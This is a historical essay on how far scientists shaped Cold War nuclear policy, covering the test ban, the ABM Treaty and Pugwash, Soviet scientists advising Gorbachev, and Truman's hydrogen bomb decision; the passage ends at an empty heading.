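The historians Robert Divine and Lawrence Wittner give the public much more of the credit. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test called Bravo contaminated about 5,000 square miles of the Pacific and exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, to fallout. One crew member died. Strontium-90 from later tests got into food. Stevenson, who ran against Eisenhower in 1952 and 1956, supported a test ban, and opposition to testing spread through many countries.

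Officials often discussed this opposition. In December 1959 Vice President Nixon concluded a cabinet discussion by saying that Eisenhower could hardly announce new tests just after a goodwill tour and just before a summit. The next March, Secretary of State Christian Herter and others reminded McCone that people around the world opposed testing. Kennedy told his advisers in August 1961 that the country should resume testing fairly soon but that the United Nations made this a serious political problem. Public opposition therefore affected the timing of tests, and it probably explains why both presidents kept negotiating despite strong pressure to test.

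The final treaty also fits the fallout explanation well. Underground tests release little fallout if the explosion stays contained, so a treaty that moved testing underground satisfied much of the protest while the arms race went on. But the dispute over detection would have led to the same terms, so the terms alone are not enough to choose between the explanations. The two explanations also overlap, since scientists outside government had helped to alarm the public about fallout.

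Neither explains why agreement came in 1963. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests four years earlier, when people were already frightened of fallout, and Khrushchev had turned it down. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more interested in an agreement, but months of further talks about inspections failed. In June 1963 Kennedy called for better relations in a speech at American University, which Khrushchev praised as the best by any president since Roosevelt.

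Khrushchev had other reasons. He worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons and about an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet. He was also quarrelling openly with China, which was preparing its first test. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator in Moscow, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. The three governments signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after the White House met the Joint Chiefs' conditions on continued testing.

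Bridger's claim that Wiesner was crucial is hard to reconcile with this unless it means that Wiesner helped keep Kennedy interested during two discouraging years. That was a real contribution, and the private contacts scientists made through Pugwash may have been one too. But the advisers' claim to influence is strongest for the earlier period, from the Bethe report to the spring of 1960. The offer became a treaty because Khrushchev changed his mind about it in 1963. He had understood it since 1959, and American scientists could not have made him change his mind.

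### Why scientists lost ground after Kennedy

If presidents' wishes determined what advisers could achieve, PSAC should have lost influence when presidents stopped sharing its outlook. Hamblin, reviewing Wang's history, writes that the committee fitted Eisenhower "like a glove" and his successors far less well. Eisenhower disliked expensive weapons and was content to have enough of them, so he welcomed advisers who doubted what engineers and generals promised. They had good reason to doubt projects like the nuclear-powered bomber, on which, according to Wang, the government wasted $1 billion. PSAC later opposed Kennedy's manned space programme, Johnson's faith in technology in Vietnam and Nixon's missile defences. In Wang's account, its influence was already declining under Kennedy, although he gave Wiesner one of the more important roles any science adviser has had.

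Bridger emphasises the scientists' own behaviour. According to Hymans's review of *Scientists at War*, elite scientists in the 1950s and early 1960s felt honoured to serve and stayed even when they lost an argument. They broadly accepted the Cold War and could persuade governments to correct how they were waging it. DuBridge and others were still doing this under Nixon, pushing him to support ratifying the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare and to cut back the use of defoliants in Vietnam. But as scientists disagreed more, officials listened to them less, which made the scientists angrier. From the late 1960s many left government service in frustration, and by the early 1980s their professional associations openly opposed SDI.

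Bridger also offers a structural explanation. When the Pentagon spread its research money to new companies and less prestigious universities, it no longer depended on a few elite institutions and could ignore the physicists who worked there. Hymans doubts this. Political scientists disagree about whether an interest group gains power by concentrating in a few places or by spreading across many legislators' districts. One theory holds that a group does best with a concentrated leadership and a widely scattered base. By that theory, elite scientists should have become stronger, because American science came to look much like that. The newer universities still hired from the elite ones, and elite scientists still ran the professional associations.

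Hymans suggests two other causes. The first is that professors lost their say over Pentagon funding on campus to university administrators, who thought more like the officials they dealt with. During the Vietnam War, committees of teachers and students at Princeton and MIT had helped set the conditions on which their colleagues could take Pentagon money. The second cause is religion. From the mid-1970s, evangelical Christians challenged the assumption that scientists have special insight into the truth, and Reagan appealed to faith when he talked about national security. Hymans therefore thinks nothing mainstream scientists said could have turned Reagan and his followers against SDI.

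Both suggestions explain the 1980s better than the decade before. Nixon abolished PSAC in 1973, before the religious revival that Hymans describes had much effect on national politics, and Wang traces the committee's decline back to Kennedy, when professors still had considerable power on their campuses. A simpler explanation for the early losses is that PSAC kept opposing commitments that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon had already made. Eisenhower had asked his scientists whether he could safely stop testing, but nobody in the White House was asking PSAC whether to go to the moon.

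## The view that scientists worked through the public and foreign colleagues

PSAC's members lost influence over presidents during the 1960s, but many of them took their case against missile defence to magazine readers, senators and physicists in Moscow. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty that gave the scientists much of what they wanted. Some historians and political scientists conclude that scientists had the most influence when they bypassed their own government, either by rousing the public or by persuading foreign colleagues who could talk to their own leaders.

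### How an idea gets into two governments

Political scientists call a group of this kind an epistemic community. Its members are experts who share a theory of cause and effect in some area of policy. Officials accept them as authorities, and they bring the theory to more than one government. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that American arms control specialists formed such a community and that the ABM Treaty put their theory into practice. Leaders had no experience of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries, so they relied on the specialists' models.

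According to the theory, defending a country against missiles could make everyone less safe. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds interceptors that can stop 200. If the other country attacks first, 800 warheads get through. But if the defended country attacks first and destroys 800 warheads on the ground, its interceptors can stop all 200 that remain. In a crisis, both countries then have a reason to fire early. Even in calm times, the undefended country will probably build more warheads to overwhelm the interceptors, because warheads cost less than they do.

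Adler did not think the theory won on its merits alone. The specialists belonged to several factions that shared rivals, and their ideas could become policy only if politicians adopted them.

Evangelista (1995) argued in *The paradox of state strength* that Western and Soviet supporters of disarmament had considerable success in the 1980s, when the Soviet state was still highly centralised. Few people could get an idea to the leader, but once he accepted it, not many others could block it. After 1989 campaigners had more freedom to promote their policies but less success in getting them carried out. This argument requires a leader who is willing to listen, so it is close to the view that advice worked when a president wanted it, but it adds that the advice could come from abroad.

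### The fight over missile defence in Washington

By 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), rockets meant to intercept incoming warheads, and the Soviets were building a system around Moscow. On 6 December the Joint Chiefs unanimously urged President Johnson to build an American system. McNamara, still defence secretary, opposed it. He suggested that Johnson ask Congress for the money but not spend it until diplomats had asked the Soviets about a mutual limit, and Johnson agreed.

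Four weeks later, on 4 January 1967, McNamara brought in scientists to support him. All four men who had served as science adviser since 1957 came to the White House, along with all three who had run research at the Pentagon. York, who was among them, recalled that everyone answered no to the simple question of whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether the country should deploy it.

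Few scientific advisers have had better access than those at the meeting, but Johnson had already accepted McNamara's compromise, so the meeting mostly helped McNamara defend it against the chiefs. Scientists may have influenced McNamara's own opinion earlier, since Harold Brown had advised him on missile defence for years. McNamara also had figures from a 1964 Pentagon study led by Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, which found that the Soviet Union could cancel out an American defence for less than the defence would cost.

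In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara explained that if the Soviets defended themselves against missiles, the United States would have to build more missiles. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was immoral. By then American physicists had been making McNamara's argument to Soviet scientists for more than three years.

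With no Soviet agreement and an election approaching, Johnson decided to build a missile defence. In September McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin system against the small number of missiles China might soon have, in a speech that mostly argued against missile defence. Sentinel would cost about $5 billion. McNamara estimated that a heavy defence against the Soviet Union would cost $40 billion, which was reason enough to avoid one even without the argument that missile defences were destabilizing. The scientists' advice did not stop deployment, although it may have helped to keep the system small.

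Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe then took the argument to the public, explaining in the March 1968 *Scientific American* how an attacker could get past Sentinel. In space, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead, so a missile can release many balloons that look like warheads to radar. An attacker can also scatter clouds of fine wire, or explode a warhead high up so that the disturbed air blinds the radar below. They thought that China could master these techniques by the time it had missiles to use them on, and that Sentinel would meanwhile encourage the Soviets to build more weapons.

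That June the Senate still voted 52 to 34 against delaying the system. Opposition then grew quickly, partly because the Army had started looking for land near Boston, Chicago and Seattle for some of Sentinel's nuclear-armed interceptors. Residents packed public meetings to object. Physicists from the Argonne laboratory helped to organise the protests around Chicago, but many of their neighbours simply did not want hydrogen bombs nearby. The new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, suspended the work in February 1969. In March Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved its first sites to missile fields in North Dakota and Montana.

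The protesters changed the form of the programme within weeks, which the advisers had failed to do in private. But the new plan met the residents' objections better than the scientists'. In principle, protecting missiles is less dangerous than protecting cities, because it preserves a country's ability to retaliate. Critics such as Wolfgang Panofsky still complained that Nixon was using parts designed for another purpose, including a few expensive radars that an enemy could easily destroy.

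Former insiders including Bethe, York, Kistiakowsky and Panofsky testified against Safeguard in the Senate, while Teller supported it. The testimony also showed that an official might cite a scientist after consulting him very little. When asked which independent experts the Pentagon had consulted, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard named Panofsky. Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport.

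On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat it, though Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. Opponents of missile defence had gained sixteen votes in fourteen months. The scientists deserve some credit, since few senators could have challenged the Pentagon on radar without them. Vietnam had also made senators more suspicious of the military, and the site protests had shown them that voters cared.

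The vote's effect on the treaty is harder to judge. Nixon and Kissinger argued that the Soviets would agree to limits only if the United States had a system to give up. If they were right, the scientists' opposition to the system nearly prevented the treaty they wanted. But senators' resistance also made it unlikely that Congress would ever pay for a nationwide defence, which gave Nixon a reason to trade Safeguard away while it still had bargaining value.

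### Persuading Soviet scientists

The Pugwash conferences gave American physicists a way to meet their Soviet counterparts. The idea came from a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, attended the first meeting in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which the businessman Cyrus Eaton funded. About 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967, according to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). They came by invitation only, and the organisers hoped they would pass ideas quietly to their governments.

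Large conferences were not ideal for changing minds. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, gives much of the credit to a smaller American-Soviet study group that grew out of a 1960 Pugwash meeting. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side from 1962 to 1975. Jeremy Stone, later director of the Federation of American Scientists, also went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for limiting ABMs.

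The best evidence that these meetings changed someone's mind concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who headed the Soviet Pugwash group. Joseph Rotblat, one of Pugwash's founders, told the sociologist Metta Spencer that Millionshchikov had defended ABMs at a conference in India as a way to protect the Soviet people, and that Jack Ruina had given a paper arguing against them (Spencer 1994, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*). At their next discussion, in Venice, Millionshchikov still argued for ABMs but wanted far more detail on how they would affect the arms race. Rotblat concluded that Millionshchikov was now arguing the American case to Soviet generals and collecting answers to their objections. Soon afterwards, Millionshchikov openly agreed with the Americans.

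Rotblat was guessing about what Millionshchikov said in Moscow, and was remembering events from thirty years earlier. He thought the conference in India took place in 1965 and the one in Venice a year later. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a detailed case study drawing mainly on Evangelista, Rani writes that Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after thought those meetings had changed his mind. The accounts agree that his views changed but differ on when.

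He probably also needed the contact. A Soviet physicist could read American articles about missile defence, but these were usually about American interests. At Pugwash, someone he had known for years could explain why ABMs would be bad for the Soviet Union, and come back the next year to answer his objections. Rani notes that some Soviet citizens came to oppose ABMs through reading and reflection, without attending Pugwash, but according to Evangelista they were unusually independent thinkers.

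### Why the Soviet government changed its position

Kosygin rejected McNamara's argument in June 1967. A year later the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on both missiles and defences. Talks began in November 1969, and by the end of 1970 the Soviets were proposing a treaty on ABMs alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. Kubbig credits the American scientists with this radical change in Soviet policy.

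According to Rani, Soviet participants had access to Brezhnev, Kosygin and members of the government's arms control commission, either directly or through senior colleagues. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official disagreed. Their disagreement caught the political leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group that December. At an important meeting about offensive weapons, the Academy's president, who had probably discussed arms control with colleagues from Pugwash, argued for a strategy based on deterrence.

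Records of what the scientists told the leaders about ABMs are much scarcer. Evangelista worked in the archives of the Academy, the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry, but according to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes on a conversation with him, he found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. He therefore has to rely partly on circumstantial evidence: Soviet leaders began to explain their position in terms of strategic stability at about the time that well-connected scientists were promoting the idea. Rani points out that Soviet officials might have used American language simply because they were negotiating with Americans.

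The Soviet decision to sign the ABM Treaty has several other explanations. The missile defence system around Moscow was performing badly, and Soviet engineers may have told the leadership that no better one was coming. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms agreement for its own sake, and both Evangelista and the political scientist Stuart Kaufman regard this as an important motive. In *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy*, Kaufman finds that the interests of Soviet military organisations explain the treaty best. American officials could also make the case against missile defences themselves, as McNamara had done at Glassboro.

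Supporters of Safeguard attributed the Soviet change of policy to bargaining. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced his government was ready to talk on 27 June 1968, three days after the Senate voted to go ahead with Sentinel. The vote came too late to have caused the whole change, but the Soviets had known since the previous September that the United States planned to build a system. They had good reason to fear an ABM race against a richer country with better electronics.

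Timing is a problem for the strongest claims about Pugwash. If Millionshchikov changed his mind in 1964 or 1965, his new opinion had not reached Kosygin, or had not convinced him, by the summer of 1967. Leaders accepted the argument over the next three years, and something besides the conferences must help to explain why. Technical failures and the American programme both fit those years better.

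Rani thinks two possibilities are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have given up on ABM technology, in which case they could trade it away without losing much and did not need to believe in strategic stability. Or they may still have hoped to build a useful defence, in which case the scientists' warnings were probably necessary to make them give it up. In a reply to a reader, Rani added that the Americans might have obtained a treaty even without Pugwash, by proposing strict limits themselves. On this account, scientists helped to decide what the Soviets offered and how willingly, which is a weaker claim than that they produced the treaty.

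The two governments signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. Rani doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race, because neither country was about to build a large defence and the Soviet stockpile kept growing anyway. She thinks it helped mainly by improving relations and making later agreements easier.

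### Velikhov's committee and Gorbachev

Reagan's SDI speech in March 1983 revived the old contacts between American and Soviet scientists. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy, organised a Committee of Soviet Scientists. According to von Hippel (2013), the committee wrote to American scientists, reminding them that in the late 1960s they had convinced senior Soviet physicists that missile defences were futile and counterproductive, and asking whether they had changed their minds. Stone replied that the Federation of American Scientists had not, and the Soviets invited its leaders to Moscow that November.

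Frank von Hippel, the Federation's chairman and a grandson of James Franck, was one of the Americans involved. *Citizen Scientist*, by von Hippel and Kurokawa, recounts from his point of view how, after Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, the Americans learned that the academicians they had been brainstorming with were now advising Gorbachev.

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited Reagan to do the same. Reagan refused, partly because his officials said they could not verify a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, then made an agreement with Velikhov's Academy, and in July 1986 American seismologists began setting up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

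The seismic stations are better evidence of foreign scientists' influence than the moratorium, which Gorbachev could have thought of without them, since Khrushchev had announced one in 1958. For decades Soviet governments had treated requests to put foreign instruments and inspectors on their territory as cover for spying. Then a private American group, working through a Soviet physicist whom Gorbachev trusted, put equipment beside one of the country's most secret places. It is hard to see who else would have proposed this, and the Soviet military had strong reasons to object.

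But the scientists had no such influence in Washington. The United States went on testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. The Soviets let the American seismologists stay but made them switch off their instruments during Soviet tests. The moratorium and monitoring weakened the claim that nobody could verify a ban, but Reagan's officials had other reasons for testing, including SDI.

SDI also threatened to block any agreement on offensive weapons. Roald Sagdeev, Velikhov's deputy on the committee, led studies of how the Soviet Union should respond. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* reports that the studies advised against building a Soviet version and proposed much cheaper countermeasures. If these countermeasures worked, the Soviet Union could safely reduce its missiles whatever the Americans did in space.

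Gorbachev had this advice before the Reykjavik summit but still made deep cuts depend on limits to SDI. He changed his mind over the next few months. In December 1986 he let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return to Moscow from internal exile, having persuaded the Politburo to agree, according to Physics Today. At a forum of scientists in February 1987, Sakharov publicly argued that the Soviet Union should stop tying arms cuts to SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in December 1987.

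Gorbachev was hearing the same advice from politicians, so this sequence does not by itself show that Sakharov was decisive. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest political advisers, sent him a memorandum recommending a separate deal, and the Politburo agreed the next day. Gorbachev had also learned at Reykjavik that holding out for limits on SDI could prevent agreement on everything else. The scientists probably had more influence on how he saw the risk than on when he acted. Sagdeev's studies made it easier for him to resist Soviet weapons designers, who had been working on space weapons of their own.

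Von Hippel and Kurokawa also list the withdrawal of 5,000 Soviet tanks from eastern Europe among the policies that followed. Rotblat claimed some credit for the thinking behind the withdrawal. Pugwash members had promoted "non-offensive defence", in which armies could protect their own country but not invade another, and the British economist Robert Neild had exchanged letters with Gorbachev about it. Spencer, who was interviewing Soviet officials and scientists at the time, told Rotblat that none of them had confirmed getting such ideas from the West.

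Zubok argues in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that earlier leaders were less receptive because they remembered the German invasion of 1941, were determined never to have inferior weapons again, and wanted nuclear parity with the United States whatever it took. This supports Evangelista's claim that the scientists needed the right leader. It also means that much of the change in Soviet policy was due to whatever brought Gorbachev to power and made him want to spend less on weapons.

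Many observers give Reagan sole credit for ending the Cold War, while others stress the Soviet economy. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few rough accounts of the economic pressure. They cited Evangelista's book as an example of work on ideas. A weak economy could explain why Gorbachev wanted to cut the military burden, but it does not explain why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan.

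### Rubinson's review and its witnesses

Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) surveyed historians' work on the organisation. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the review through the Urban Institute, and Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) summarised it. Rubinson found that historians linked Pugwash above all with the treaties of 1963 and 1972, and that people closely involved in negotiating each treaty had credited the conferences directly. He thought Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy might have peaked in the 1980s. Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his opposition to nuclear weapons, especially through Velikhov and another adviser, Georgy Arbatov. Rubinson also reported Lawrence Wittner's conclusion that the wider antinuclear movement had heavily influenced Gorbachev.

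These findings are surprisingly favourable, given that the same historian's dissertation described the scientists' "consistent defeat". This is partly because the review of Pugwash covers influence on the Soviet Union, where scientists seem to have done better, as well as on Washington. But the review also collects other people's claims, many of them from participants.

The participants' testimony deserves some weight, because they saw the decisions being made and politicians don't often credit others for their own treaties. But a retired statesman risks little by praising a peace organisation, and Gorbachev could sincerely thank scientists for shaping his thinking without knowing what he would have done if he had never met them. Rotblat was more careful than some of his admirers. He believed that Pugwash had influenced Yuri Andropov, Gorbachev's patron, but told Spencer that he had no "definite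 evidence".

In September 1972 Millionshchikov wrote a report on fifteen years of Pugwash for the leadership of the Soviet Academy. He listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. Evangelista calls the report valuable but notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

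The favourable assessments are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Rani relies mostly on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*. Rubinson's review calls that book the "most groundbreaking work on Pugwash", according to the EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Karnofsky relies on Rubinson, and says he has not examined a highly detailed case for Pugwash's impact. Much of the argument therefore depends on one scholar's reading of a sparse Soviet record.

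The claim about 1963 is weaker than the one about 1972. British Pugwash (2025) says that American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 meeting developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor earthquakes and explosions without inspectors, and that the meeting influenced the 1963 treaty. The boxes were a sensible answer to the dispute about detecting underground tests, but the treaty did not cover those tests, so it did not need the boxes. Pugwash may still have helped by keeping the two sides talking, though the negotiators had many other reasons to agree.

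### Governments at the Pugwash table

Historians who have studied the records of national Pugwash groups are more cautious. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish between directly influencing a government's policy and changing the climate of opinion in which it makes policy. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have had direct influence. Many of the relevant records are still secret, and informal channels leave few traces even in open records. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call Pugwash's impact on world politics "modest".

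Pugwash's founders said that scientists attended as individuals and could set aside national loyalties because they shared the language of science. Kraft and Sachse describe these claims as myths that were essential to the project. The leaders knew that these ideals were mostly unattainable but used them to build trust. At the meetings, participants regularly took positions along national and Cold War lines.

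The Soviet government chose who could attend the Pugwash conferences and hoped to use them for propaganda. Under Soviet and Communist Party control, Czechoslovak scientists could not take part independently, and China's government managed its delegation to serve its own interests. Evangelista and colleagues add that American participants sometimes kept in close contact with the White House, partly because Soviet colleagues then took them more seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of an official arms control advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

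Japanese scientists wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and they complained that the American and Soviet delegates of the 1960s mostly discussed how to live with them. The American case against anti-ballistic missiles was an argument for keeping each country open to nuclear retaliation. If Pugwash spread that idea, doing so also made abolition harder to discuss.

Rotblat recalled that the Soviet delegation was supervised at the first meeting. Its head did not speak English and depended on a translator, whom Rotblat took to be from the KGB. The translator changed the delegation head's words until Eugene Rabinowitch, an American participant who had grown up in St Petersburg, pointed it out. Some eminent Soviet physicists, such as Lev Artsimovich, spoke freely anyway. Others stopped coming, and Rotblat presumed that they had said too much.

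Close supervision made Soviet scientists less independent, but it may have helped the Americans' arguments reach the Soviet leadership, because the people sent to watch conferences also reported back. Rani recounts Evangelista's suggestion that one KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported directly to the leadership. Brezhnev may have learned about the case against missile defence partly through such reports.

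## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950, which every view claims

Each of the four views can claim Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. He went against his most eminent scientific advisers after a meeting that lasted seven minutes, so perhaps their advice hardly counted. But other scientists had thought of the weapon and lobbied for it. Bundy believed that a president who asked more questions might have found a better option. Secrecy kept most American scientists out of the discussion, and opponents of the bomb complained afterwards that they had been unable to make their case in public. While Truman was deciding, in the winter of 1949–50, neither the American nor the Soviet government raised the subject with the other, and both countries already had hydrogen bombs when scientists first met at Pugwash in 1957.

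### Scientists who kept changing their minds

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and it uses an atomic bomb to start the reaction. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), physicists understood from the beginning that such a weapon's explosive power would have no upper limit, because more deuterium would make a bigger explosion and deuterium cost only cents per gram. But deuterium fuses at hundreds of millions of degrees, and by 1944 physicists at Los Alamos feared that it would cool too quickly to burn. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, would make ignition easier, but tritium had to come from reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs.

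In June 1945 the Scientific Panel, which had just endorsed using the atomic bomb on Japan, advised Stimson to have scientists study thermonuclear weapons. Its four members later changed their minds, some more than once.

| Member | June 1945 | Late 1945 | 1947 to September 1949 | Winter of 1949–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | For, with doubts | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviets would also hold back |
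| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid it little attention | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | Dropped his opposition | For |

Teller supported the Super throughout, but even he had stopped expecting much from it. He recalled that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months. On 23 August 1949, six days before the first Soviet atomic test, he put it last on a list of subjects for a weapons meeting.

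Galison and Bernstein link these changes to events: the destruction of Hiroshima, the failure of talks on international control at the end of 1946, and the Soviet test. The effect of world politics on the scientists' advice is at least as clear as the effect of that advice on policy. The reversals also gave the scientists' opponents an argument. Strauss reminded Truman that some of those who objected to the Super on moral grounds in 1949 had urged work on it before Hiroshima.

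### The campaign of October 1949

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Most officials were astonished, although physicists had predicted that the Soviets would need four or five years after the war to build an atomic bomb, and it had taken them four. Within a week the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a list of 23 possible ways to improve American weapons, including an all-out effort on the Super. The GAC was in less of a hurry. Oppenheimer told David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, that its members wanted to see how the public and the government reacted, and he expected them to meet again in early December.

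Strauss, then one of the AEC's five commissioners, did not want to wait. In a memorandum on 5 October, he proposed a "quantum jump", with a commitment of talent and money like the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He took the memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, the Joint Committee's chairman, and sent it to Truman through Sidney Souers, the president's national security aide. Galison and Bernstein think Truman had probably never had to consider the Super before.

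At Berkeley, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez had independently reached the same conclusion. They flew to Los Alamos to consult Teller and others, then had lunch with McMahon in Washington on 10 October. They told him that the Soviets might already be ahead, and that for the first time they feared the United States could lose a war. Their reasons were that Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, was an expert on light elements, and that the Soviets would find it hard to match the American stockpile of ordinary atomic bombs. Three days later John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told his staff that they knew almost nothing about Soviet work. But on 17 October McMahon wrote to the AEC that there was reason to fear the Soviets had given the Super top priority.

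The scientists' campaign had one clear effect, on timing. The AEC asked the GAC to meet at the end of October instead of in December. But pressure also came from the Joint Committee, which had put the Super on its list before Strauss wrote his memorandum, so Truman would probably have faced the question within months anyway.

### The General Advisory Committee's weekend

Early in October, Conant told Oppenheimer that the government would build the Super "over my dead body". Oppenheimer was less certain, and replied on 21 October that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, though he thought it dangerous to treat it as the way to save the country.

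Eight of the nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should avoid one. The AEC had asked the committee whether the Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. The military visitors did not agree on an answer. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the Super's main value would be psychological.

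On Saturday afternoon the committee's members still disagreed. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Conant flatly opposed the weapon, that Fermi thought they had to explore it, and that Rabi expected the government to go ahead whatever they said. By Sunday all eight opposed developing it. Lilienthal thought that without Conant the committee might well have supported it.

The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. They recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and developing smaller bombs for the battlefield. They also supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to burn more efficiently. They did not exaggerate the technical problems of the Super either. York stresses in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that they gave an imaginative effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They doubted that it would destroy more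 area per dollar than existing bombs, and they objected that it would be useful mainly for killing civilians.

They divided over what to do about the Soviet Union. Conant drafted the majority opinion, which Oppenheimer, DuBridge and three others signed. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally and thought this might set an example. They also thought the American stockpile of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built a Super and used it.

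Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because any country that tried to build a Super would have to test it and others would probably detect the test. The Americans had just discovered the Soviet atomic bomb this way, when an aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris.

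Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both opinions. The majority did not explain why they now wanted no work on the Super after accepting slow work on it since 1947. Fermi and Rabi thought atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with, but also implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets got it. They did not explain why it would.

DuBridge later made a more careful case to Lilienthal. A thousandfold increase in energy destroys only about a hundred times the area, and he thought thirty atomic bombs would do the same job as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs. Allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same cost.

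### How Truman decided

The AEC's commissioners split three to two on 9 November. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed the Super, while Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it. Around that time Strauss asked Smyth in writing whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. Smyth answered yes to both, but wrote "I don't know" when asked whether the United States could then do without one.

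Truman now had divided advice from the agency responsible for the weapon. On 19 November he turned to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson leaned towards the Super, and Acheson's opinion would settle the matter. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word letter arguing that there was no moral difference between one Super and the 143 atomic bombs that could destroy the same area. Karl Compton, who had advised on the atomic bomb in 1945, also wrote to Truman in favour of the Super.

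The Joint Chiefs took a formal position on 23 November and expanded it in a paper on 13 January. They argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. They wanted a determined effort rather than a crash programme, and expected to spend $100–200 million finding out whether the Super would work. By 19 January Truman had told his staff that the paper made sense, although his committee of three had met only once and would not report until 31 January.

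Acheson had consulted Oppenheimer and Conant. According to a colleague, Acheson could not understand how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". Oppenheimer then seems to have given up a plan to appeal to Truman directly. Acheson's own policy planners disagreed with each other. George Kennan, the outgoing director, had moral and strategic objections to the Super, while his successor, Paul Nitze, wanted it.

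On 31 January 1950 Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal agreed to recommend going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, at least as far as a test. Acheson wanted to postpone the decision on production but dropped the idea because Johnson objected. When they took their report to the White House, Lilienthal began to explain his doubts and Truman cut him short. Acheson's assistant for atomic energy later recounted that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when everyone nodded, said, "In that case, we have no choice." Truman approved the recommendation within seven minutes of their arrival.

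Truman announced only that the AEC would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets. The news came too late to affect the January decision, but it helped persuade Truman to issue a secret order on 10 March to prepare for production. At that point, nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work.

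### Whether advice could have changed the result

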